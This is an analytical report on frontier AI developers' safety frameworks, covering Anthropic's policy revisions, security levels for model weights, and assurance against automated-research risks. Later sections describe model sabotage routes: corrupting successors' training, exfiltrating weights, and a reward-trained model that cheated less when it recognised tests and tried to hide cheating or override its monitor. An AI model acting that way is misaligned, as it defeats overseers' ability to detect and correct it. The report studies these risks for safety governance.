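Anthropic faced a decision of this kind just before the rewrite. On 10 February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential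 for sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. The determination may well have been right, but outsiders had little way to tell whether the incentive had distorted it.

The new policy made it easier to declare a crossing, and Anthropic has since done so. In a filing for its share offering on 10 November 2026, it stated that it had met the policy's current threshold for automated AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model to have crossed the threshold. Karnofsky's argument would lead one to expect such an early declaration. Securities law offers another explanation, since a company can be sued for leaving a material risk out of its prospectus.

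The declaration did not require a halt. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. The first commitment in its appendix might apply once Anthropic had a highly capable model or was about to have one, but only with clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. That would be hard to claim a few months after OpenAI trained Astra.

### Broken promise or overdue correction

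Mowshowitz objects that people relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, that Anthropic benefited from their reliance, and that breaking the promise makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He does not argue that Anthropic should have paused merely because it once promised to, and he thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to act on the old policy.

He has good evidence that people relied on the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not withstand state-backed hackers. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic had evidently not read it.

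Hubinger later replied that he had only meant that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Karnofsky had always expected fundamental changes, but he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of unilateral commitment. Drake Thomas, another employee, wrote that the first version and many staff statements had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they were, that this showed poor judgement, and that he was among those at fault. But he also saw it as a partial success that companies had tried precise thresholds voluntarily and found that they worked badly before any legislature had made them law.

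Anthropic reserved the right to amend its policy from the beginning, so changing it did not breach the text. Readers could still reasonably expect amendments to adjust the safeguards and leave the commitment to stop in place. The timing also supports Mowshowitz. According to Thomas, many staff could see early discussion of something like the new approach in January 2025, yet the version published that May repeated the old commitment with no sign of doubt. Discussing a change is not the same as deciding on it, and the board approved this one only shortly before Anthropic published it. But people deciding whether to work for Anthropic or invest in it would have wanted to know about the discussion.

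Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, also reacted negatively at first. A pause commitment had made deploying a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to a company's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They doubted that a report admitting to high risk would get the same attention, and they worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They pointed out that Anthropic could have added commitments that were easy to meet, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

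Anthropic changed its mind after comparing three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which it believed would have meant losing its place at the frontier. It could have kept the commitment and later used the escape clause, but that would have given it an incentive to describe its marginal risk as small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and publish more about its risks. It preferred the third option, partly because it had never thought a pause likely.

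A fourth option would have been to keep the commitment for safeguards that Anthropic knew it could provide. For example, the company promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to maintain them. A promise to pause in that case would have added little burden and kept a definite default for at least part of the policy.

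Karnofsky argued against waiting, saying the old requirements were already distorting Anthropic's work. He conceded that keeping them until the company needed the escape clause would not obviously have been wrong. He also thought that a unilateral pause in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. OpenAI's slowdown a few months later suggests that a leading company can withstand a slowdown of weeks, but it is little evidence about the years-long pause Karnofsky had in mind.

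Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to use competitors' conduct as an excuse to continue whatever the risk, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This is some evidence against him, because the company stopped something valuable that its policy did not require it to stop. But the pause covers only general release, and a few days are too short a test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause, called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It added that the company would stop if it ever came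 to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so a halt now depends on what its leaders believe at the time.

### What other developers allow themselves

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also take competitors into account. Their entries in the table are based on the frameworks they published in 2025, but OpenAI was rewriting its framework in autumn 2026.

| Developer | What releases it | What it must do then |
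|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Another developer passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to, and poses a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | It has no clear lead, and at least one close competitor lacks a strong argument for safety | Follow its own plan, explain itself in a Risk Report, and get board and trust approval if marginal risk is a major reason |
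| OpenAI | Another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind | Other relevant developers do not adopt similar protections | Nothing specified |
| Meta | Its model does not "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Nothing, because its top threshold does not apply |

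OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of these, since OpenAI must confirm what the other developer has done and keep its own safeguards stronger. Google DeepMind's is the loosest, because Google DeepMind recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and makes its own adoption of them depend on what others do. Anthropic adopted a similar position in 2026. Meta doesn't need an escape clause for its top threshold because it defined that threshold by marginal risk. If another company's model already makes an attack possible, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it and so does not meet the threshold.

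When one developer uses such a clause, it can also give another developer grounds to use its own. Suppose a careless company releases a dangerous system and OpenAI lowers its safeguards to slightly above that company's level. OpenAI has followed its own rule, but a third developer can now point to two competitors with weak protection instead of one. OpenAI's commitment to stay more protective than the other company slows this process but doesn't stop it.

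### Telling an honest revision from a waiver

A developer that learns something about a risk should revise its rules. Changing a requirement because it was wrong is an honest revision, but changing it because it was about to constrain the developer works as a waiver. Outsiders can't know the developer's motive, though they can check some facts that tend to go with one or the other.

Timing is the easiest to check. A change made years before a requirement falls due probably isn't an attempt to avoid it, but one made after a model may have crossed the threshold deserves suspicion. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite falls in between. The company had not declared that any model had crossed the higher thresholds, but its leaders thought this was reasonably likely to happen within two years. OpenAI began rewriting its framework when it already had a model that might be Critical, but it had slowed its work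 first, so it did not avoid the delay through the rewrite.

Readers can also check whether the company stated in advance what would justify loosening the rule. Anthropic's old clause allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It then removed the commitment while acknowledging that the situation it feared had not arisen. The distorted incentives Karnofsky described may be a good reason for the change, but they were not the reason the company had given in advance.

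A third check is whether the new rule is stricter anywhere, since a pure waiver only removes requirements. The February rewrite added regular Risk Reports that cover some unreleased models, and outside review in some cases. Later amendments were mixed. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all regular staff and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. The May amendment to the threshold for novel weapons is hard to classify because its two changes have opposite effects. It lowered the scale of harm from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it, but required that a model could substitute for a world-leading specialist, where significant help to a capable team had previously been enough.

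Publicity also matters, and Anthropic does fairly well on it. It publishes each version with a list of changes, and it explained the February rewrite at length. But it may publish an amendment on the day it takes effect, which leaves no time for anyone to object beforehand. Its November declaration appeared in a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company could fix the timing problem by giving 90 days' notice of any change that loosens a requirement and keeping the old requirement for models already in training.

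The most important test is probably who decides, because the other checks only help outsiders judge a decision the company has already made. Under Anthropic's policy, the trust must approve a decision to continue that rests mainly on marginal risk. But the board only has to consult the trust to amend the policy, so it could remove that approval requirement without the trust's consent.

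## Security against state attackers

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it cited protecting model weights from the most capable states as its example of a requirement that no company could meet alone. Engineers can already describe much of this protection, down to the shielding around the server racks, but no developer can order it and have it working within a few months.

### Why theft undoes other safeguards

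The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage and are expensive to produce. In its 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids that cost. To run the model, they then need only its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of text.

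Most protections against misuse work only while the developer is running the model. The developer can screen requests, suspend accounts and watch for suspicious patterns, but it can't do any of this for a copy on somebody else's machines. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, so a stolen copy would still refuse at first, but a thief can remove that training, as Thiergart explained in *Security* (2025), a talk she gave as co-leader of the task force drafting the SL5 standard.

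Withdrawing a dangerous product doesn't recover a model file that has already been stolen. A rule that requires excellent filters but allows weak security therefore protects the public only from people who use the official service.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. For each of its five security levels, it listed the measures needed to stop the attackers that level covers.

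| Level | Attackers | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Ordinary commercial security products and cloud services |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Industry best practice throughout the company, with weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying difficult, and two independent layers of security |
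| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, and eight independent layers |

At SL3, the developer has to assume that an attacker may already be inside, either as an employee or through a software flaw that nobody else knows about. The developer reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a simple interface that doesn't let them read the weights. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and an elite outside team tests the defenses by trying to steal the weights.

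At SL4, the developer stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It uses confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is processing them, and it audits the hardware its staff use. It also vets investors, and its security team can refuse compromises that other departments want.

Another SL4 measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, for example, copying them would take about 23 days at 1 megabyte per second and more than six years at 10 kilobytes per second. The slower rate still allows a few pages of text every second, which might be enough for a small research team but is far too slow for a service with millions of users. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were very effective and would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought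 they were useless and very disruptive.

SL5 goes further. Except when they are being used to serve customers, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, under protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. The developer makes its own hardware and software or buys them from a few extremely reliable suppliers. If a critical service breaks down, engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair it, even if customers have to wait.

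SL5 security does not make theft impossible. RAND's definition requires only that one could plausibly claim the system would thwart *most* top-priority operations, and an attacker can try more than once. If the defences stop 90 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of seven independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent. A developer therefore needs to notice failed attempts and learn from them.

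The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2025 Painter described a continuing debate about whether, and for how long, a company could keep a state out. A developer could install everything on RAND's list and still fail to convince some specialists that its weights were safe.

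### How far away the higher levels are

In 2024 RAND thought developers could complete most of the urgent steps within about a year if they prioritised them. These steps included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and starting programmes to detect disloyal employees. RAND said the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take five years, or until 2029 if work began at once. It gave no separate estimate for SL4.

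RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" mainly because it is difficult to protect systems that connect to the internet, as commercial models normally must. It expected developers to need help from the national security community. RAND thought engineers could build every measure on its list, because it had left out any that required novel research or might not be feasible. But they still had to develop several of them, including specialised hardware that would let a model answer questions without exposing its weights.

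In May 2025, Thiergart estimated from her work with leading developers that most were finishing SL2 or becoming solid at SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. This was her own impression, since companies don't publish their levels. She thought the effort towards SL5 was about three years late. Nevo, who had led the RAND study, proposed a large government programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, writing that even if American security depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states the next day, the country would be years away from being able to do it.

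Since then, the clearest progress has been in planning. The task force grew from around 40 people in May 2025 to a technical group of 100 by March 2026, when Thiergart and colleagues published their draft standard. The draft turns RAND's general description into an architecture. Research takes place on an isolated network that contains "weight enclaves", more restricted areas where only approved and signed code can run. Each enclave occupies a single building, and its connection to the outside is physically too slow to extract the weights.

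Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had also launched the "moonshot" research projects its policy calls for, which explore unconventional ways to resist the world's best-resourced attackers. The name suggests that the company is quite unsure whether they will work.

The case for government help has hardly changed. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still argued that SL5 required authority and capabilities that only a government has, and that private companies had too little reason to pay for it. So RAND's 2024 judgement needs only a small revision. There is now a draft of what to build, but SL5 is still not ready for developers to deploy.

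The attackers are improving as well. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo said that a frontier model had just hacked an outside company on its own. Because the levels are defined by which attackers a system can stop, measures that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer do so once criminals have such models.

### What the frameworks ask for

Painter considered RAND's report very influential on company policies. But companies that use the same scale can still choose very different levels for similar dangers.

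| Developer and capability | Security level |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, help with known chemical or biological weapons | Its own ASL-3 standard, which covers most attackers other than states |
| Anthropic, novel weapons or automated AI research | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation for the industry |
| Google DeepMind, a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties (2025) | SL2 |
| OpenAI, significantly more likely chemical or biological terrorism (2025) | No specific level |

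The last two rows rely on Nevo, who cited them as evidence that companies would not secure their models without outside pressure. If he read Google DeepMind's framework correctly, its choice of SL2 is hard to defend by RAND's definitions. SL2 stops opportunists, but stopping well-resourced terrorist organisations, which might want a model that helps cause mass casualties, requires SL3. OpenAI has since strengthened its security, isolating its most capable models in August 2026, but it did not describe the result in terms of RAND's levels.

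Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 for automated AI research also looks low. SL4 covers the standard operations of leading states, which they can carry out more than 100 times a year. A model that could replace a team of AI researchers would be an obvious target for the handful of operations a state cares about most. Thiergart and colleagues give a laboratory approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5. Anthropic wants developers at this threshold to argue that even users backed by top-tier states won't become significantly more dangerous, but it is unclear how SL4 security could support that argument.

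Anthropic would set the required level of security according to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime. If the leading states joined such a regime, developers would not have to defend their model weights against those states. Diplomacy could then replace some physical protections, such as shielded buildings, though developers would have to trust that no member was cheating.

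Security also has a weakest-link problem. If five companies have similar models and a state steals from the least protected one, the security of the other four has done little to keep that capability from the state. This supports Anthropic's view that developers need to meet the higher levels together. The argument is weaker for a company whose model is well ahead of the others, and it doesn't apply to sabotage, because a company's defences against sabotage protect it however careless its competitors are. Thiergart warned that as AI research becomes automated, rival states will have strong reasons to damage each other's systems, even if they have equally good models of their own.

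A state that fails to steal a model's weights may still steal research methods and use them to train its own model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five levels of protection for this know-how, which is harder to isolate than weights because it is scattered across code, documents and people's memories. Even a brief conversation can reveal some of it. The state would still need the computing power to train a model, so protecting the weights would at least make the attack slower and more expensive.

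### How Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was never intended to stop a state that specifically targeted the company. It was less clear about employees. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On that date, Anthropic excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Eight days later, it activated the standard with the release of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as the first deployment under ASL-3.

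Here, "sophisticated" describes an employee's access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, which might be a large group. In its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic said it would replace persistent high-level access with temporary access that another employee had to approve. This is good security practice, but under the new definition anyone who can request access counts as sophisticated and so falls outside the standard. Anthropic promised to keep improving its protection against these employees as it prepared for higher levels.

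Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two capabilities that required ASL-3. For chemical and biological weapons, the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a jailbreak that worked on every request was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees would be able to steal the weights anyway. For a model that could do an entry-level AI researcher's work, the danger was that the model might sabotage the company from inside, which generally did not depend on theft.

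Critics disputed both reasons. A single thief can cause widespread misuse if the stolen weights end up on the internet, and the incentive to steal models will grow as the models become more valuable. A hostile state or a careless competitor could also use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. ASL-3 might also have had to protect much more capable models for some time, because the next research threshold was so high. Meeting it required AI progress to reach, or be on course to reach, a pace of two years' worth in one year.

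The weapons argument still seems reasonable for the models of 2025, and one of the critics accepted that it was defensible. The argument about AI research is weaker, because the real danger of sabotage by the model doesn't make theft less dangerous.

Excluding these employees may also weaken protection against outsiders. The ASL-3 standard still covered criminal groups, which can break into an employee's computer and use that person's access. RAND noted that defences against insiders also help against attackers who pose as them. A company that excludes these employees from the standard may therefore find it harder to show that it can stop criminals who take over their accounts.

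Critics objected to the timing as much as the substance. They suspected that Anthropic had not met the earlier standard and had lowered it just before it began to apply. They acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that had met the old standard but were too costly to keep. Another possibility is that Anthropic was clearing up an ambiguity, since Karnofsky later said that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered employees with authorised access. That would be sensible before a rule takes effect, but Anthropic chose the less demanding reading, eight days before the release, and called the change minor.

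Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had needed the change, because they didn't know how many employees it covered or what security was already in place. They later disagreed about whether "insiders" included staff at the companies that run Anthropic's data centres. Critics found the amendment quickly because Anthropic published it, with its reasons and a marked-up comparison of the old and new text. Anthropic could have removed much of the suspicion by also publishing the approximate share of employees it was excluding and an outside auditor's finding on whether it had met the old standard.

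### Why the work has to start before the threshold

Meeting SL3 is already a considerable burden. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security and related work to meet ASL-3. The higher levels also require things that a company can't obtain quickly by hiring.

SL5, for example, needs AI chips that can protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them or gets hold of the hardware. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of this protection, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to resist physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so AI developers have to persuade manufacturers to include them while a chip's basic design can still change. Developers might avoid the need for some of these features by running only fixed sets of operations verified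 not to leak data, but that could make the software harder to build and use.

The draft also calls for buildings based on the American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, with shielding against radio emissions and double doors that let in one person at a time. Many developers would like to spread a training run across several data centres, but under the draft, large transfers between weight enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical drives. The draft says it is unclear whether training could continue in anything like its present form. A developer that discovers the problem after choosing its sites may have to redesign its training or build again.

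Staffing is difficult for legal as well as practical reasons. Thiergart argued that American security clearances are too slow for the industry and that many of the engineers it depends on are not US citizens. Dividing information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would also slow research badly. The draft standard proposes five grades of private vetting, but leaves open whether a company can investigate its employees thoroughly enough without government powers. Nevo thought better screening might require changes to employment law, for which the rules covering American nuclear plants offer a precedent.

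The supply chain includes data as well as equipment. Developers need to inspect components for tampering and find alternatives to suppliers they can't trust. They also have to screen outside text and code, which an attacker may have altered to corrupt the model. A longer lead time may not be enough to meet this last requirement of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues describe reliable detection as an unsolved research problem and don't know whether the necessary breakthroughs will come.

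These jobs can run in parallel, so the slowest one determines when the whole system is ready. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. If SL5 becomes available in 2028 or 2029, as the task force hopes, it would arrive roughly one to three years after that declaration. SL4, which Anthropic recommends, should arrive sooner.

A conditional rule gives a company some reason to start early, but the company also has strong reasons to wait. Nevo gave the example of a hostile state that plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war. The flaw wouldn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to spend heavily on preventing it, especially if its competitors don't. He therefore proposed that the US government help develop the security tools before anyone decides whether to require them. The full programme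 would include government-owned data centres, run by public-private partnerships and costing tens of billions of dollars. It would also give the government considerable influence over the most capable models, which some developers and citizens would have good reason to resist.

A smaller part of Nevo's proposal seems worth doing even for people who doubt that the full programme is necessary. The government would first build pilot facilities that could run models but not do their main training. These facilities would let engineers test the designs and train staff, and could also serve as emergency storage for a model found to be dangerous only after training. The developer could then keep using the model in a limited way while its own secure data centre was being built.

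## Assurance for autonomous AI and automated AI research

Proof that a model won't work against the company running it is harder to plan for than a secure building, because nobody knows what work would produce that proof or how long it would take. An inspector can check whether a server room has shielded walls, but nobody can get this proof by examining the model's weights.

### What a developer would have to show

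Anthropic recommends that a developer whose models have extensive access to sensitive systems make a strong argument that the models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It thinks this applies mainly inside AI companies for now, where a model could tamper with its successors' training and with the evidence about their safety.

A developer can argue that its model can't commit serious sabotage unnoticed, that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage, or that limits on its access and checks on its work would stop it. Anthropic expects early arguments to rely heavily on what models can't do. That argument is the simplest to make, but it gets weaker as models get more capable. The developer then has to show what a capable model would do with a real opportunity, including in untested situations.

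Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight routes to catastrophe. For example, a model might quietly do poor work on safety research, hide flaws in code for a later model to exploit, corrupt its successors' training data, or copy its weights to outside computers and keep running there. All eight involve deliberate acts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that most of the harm in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental, including damage to the company's own training process. A model that is careless with the systems it works on could do similar harm.

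Automated AI research is dangerous even if the models behave well. If AI speeds up AI development, models reach later capability thresholds sooner, but slow safeguards such as secure buildings take as long to construct as before, so the readiness gap grows for all of them.

### Why good test results prove so little

Rare failures are hard to find by testing. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, testers can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about once in 3,300 attempts. A company that gave it a million tasks could still see about 300 failures, and even one might cause serious harm if the task involved training the next model.

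That calculation also assumes that the model treats tests like ordinary work. Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward, the score a model receives in training, by whatever means worked. It then gave the model programming tasks that offered chances to cheat. According to the results Mowshowitz quotes, the model cheated significantly less when Anthropic presented the tasks as a test for cheating, and its reasoning often showed that it was holding back because the evaluators wanted that. The same framing made no significant difference before the extra training. The experiment shows that a model that cheats elsewhere can look much better in a test it recognises, but it is not evidence that ordinary Claude models do this, because Anthropic deliberately trained this one to pursue reward.

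Suppose a developer initially sees a 10 percent chance that its model is dangerously misaligned, meaning that the model pursues ends the developer would reject. The developer runs a test that a safe model would always pass. If a misaligned model would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 1 percent. If a misaligned model usually recognises the test and so passes 90 percent of the time, the estimate only falls to about 9 percent. Running more tests doesn't help much if the model can recognise all of them from the same clues.

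Developers can look for such clues in the reasoning that models write before they act. But a model can learn to leave things out of its reasoning if training rewards or penalises what it writes there. In the experiment with Opus 4.8, the specially trained model often tried to hide its cheating, or to override its monitor, when Anthropic warned of checks for cheating. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report disclosed considerable grading pressure on its models' reasoning.

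Interpretability researchers try to get around this problem by studying a model's internal activity instead of its words. Anthropic plans to make their methods a meaningful part of its alignment assessments by the time its models cross the threshold for automated AI research. The August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, defines misalignment by what a reasonable person would object to if they fully understood the model's computation, but says the interpretability tools needed to detect it directly may not exist yet.

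AI also increasingly helps produce the evidence about its own safety. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic wants risk assessments to consider carefully whether models have manipulated much of the key evidence. Evidence can also be wrong without manipulation, such as when a model makes careless mistakes or overstates its results. A safety team that relied on a model's write-ups would have to check the underlying experiments itself, which would use up much of the time the model had saved.

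Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude raised the sensible concern that a company may end up training its models to do well on whatever it measures. Such a review can catch mistakes in an argument, but it can't show that the model that wrote the review is trustworthy.

### How Anthropic's thresholds kept changing

Anthropic has also had trouble defining when it would need this kind of assurance. The table lists its main definitions, from the first policy to the current one.

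| Date | Capability threshold | What followed from crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The model can survive and copy itself without human help | ASL-3 safeguards |
| October 2024 | The same abilities become a "checkpoint", and AI research gets a threshold of its own | At the checkpoint, more testing and faster preparation |
| March 2025, level 4 | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | An "affirmative case" that the company has dealt with the risk of misaligned goals |
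| March 2025, level 5 | The model can dramatically accelerate AI progress | ASL-4 security, which Anthropic never clearly defined |
| February 2026 | One threshold replaces both levels: two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year | A "strong argument" for safety, as a recommendation to the industry |
| April 2026 | The doubling refers to AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity | No change |
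| July 2026 | AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere does not count | No change |

Some of these changes look like honest revisions. Anthropic used self-copying as a provisional trigger in 2023 while it worked out which threats mattered, and later concluded that the abilities it had described didn't call for ASL-3. It made the April change after readers pointed out that the February wording could mean two things.

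The February merger is harder to defend. It removed level 4, the threshold Anthropic was finding difficult to rule out, along with the company's duty to produce an affirmative case. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic kept its level 5 definition and moved the demand for a strong argument into its industry recommendations. A strong argument could contain much the same evidence as an affirmative case, but Anthropic only recommends it, whereas it had promised to produce an affirmative case.

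In the current policy, Anthropic concedes that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. Level 4 could have been such a threshold. For example, Anthropic could have still required the written case at that level but dropped the more demanding safeguards.

### The "double the rate of progress" test

A developer crosses the current threshold in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as before, and AI's own contribution to research is plausibly a substantial reason.

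Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. In an ordinary year, a developer uses 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so the effective scale of its training grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth, so doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold.

This standard is demanding if AI speeds up only algorithmic progress. Computing power would still grow 3-fold, so algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold. At the ordinary rate of 3-fold a year, that is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Research effort may also bring diminishing returns. If the pace of algorithmic progress grew with the square root of research effort, tripling the pace would take nine times the effort. A company whose researchers all work twice as fast could therefore be well short of the threshold.

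The July amendment deals with a different complication. If good ideas become harder to find, progress without AI tools might fall from 9-fold to 3-fold a year. AI tools that brought it back to 9-fold would have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. But the developer would be progressing no faster than before, so it would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this example AI's contribution and the slowdown might keep cancelling out.

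That makes sense as a test for runaway progress, but is a poor test of when a developer needs assurance against sabotage. A model that does most of a company's research has many chances to interfere with its successors, whether or not overall progress is speeding up. Anthropic's separate recommendation on sabotage covers some of this risk, because it applies to any model with enough access and ability.

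The doubling test also depends on how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic compares the current rate both with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest rate it had sustained before those contributions, over at least three generations of models. It then has to decide how much of any increase came from AI and how much from extra staff and chips.

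Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress, to 2 years' worth in one, as an early warning. The danger it considers most acute is growth of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year, according to the August report as Mowshowitz quotes it. With 9-fold annual growth as the baseline, that is about 3 to 10 years of progress in one, so the lower end isn't far above the warning level. If the acceleration compounds, a developer that waits for the warning to start work on a safeguard that takes a long time to build may not finish in time.

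### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for AI research. The entries below come from their 2025 frameworks.

| Developer and level | Capability threshold | Required safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | High-standard security |
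| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, research acceleration | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, research automation | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Still stronger security and a safety case |
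| Google DeepMind, deception level 1 | Without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control | Automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning |
| Google DeepMind, deception level 2 | The company can't rule this out even with automated monitoring | No settled safeguard, because research is continuing |

OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. Progress at five times the normal rate would turn 9-fold annual growth into 9⁵, or roughly 59,000-fold. A developer progressing at twice its earlier rate might have crossed Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's. However, OpenAI's framework requires a halt when its threshold is reached, while Anthropic's usually doesn't. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially", which leaves it more room for judgement than the other two.

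Google DeepMind is unusual in setting thresholds for deception itself. OpenAI listed related abilities, such as deliberately underperforming in tests and undermining safeguards, as research subjects but set no thresholds for them. Google DeepMind's safeguard for its first deception level works only if the model's written reasoning is honest and readable, which grading pressure during training can undermine. The company has a threshold but no safeguard for the second level, much as Anthropic once did for ASL-4.

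*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* quotes Google DeepMind's 2025 description of the research risk, which is that people misuse a model to obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely. This description covers theft and recklessness but barely covers a model that sabotages research on its own initiative, which is presumably why the company needed separate deception levels.

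### The cases Anthropic has made

Anthropic never had to produce the affirmative case it had promised, because it judged that no model had crossed level 4 and then removed the level. As practice, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, using the kind of evidence and argument it expected to need once a model crossed the threshold. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) summarised the risk from the summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the pilot with an internal review and a review by METR.

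Anthropic published more reports in 2026, one on Claude Opus 4.6 and another on Claude Mythos Preview. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned released model so far, even though the model sometimes took concerning actions. These reports gave outsiders much of what an affirmative case would have contained, but no rule required the reports to be convincing for development to continue.

The 186-page August Risk Report is the most developed attempt. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, and the most important is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Many of the other claims depend on it. Anthropic infers that there probably isn't any severe misalignment because it hasn't seen any, and that inference is weak if the models could hide it.

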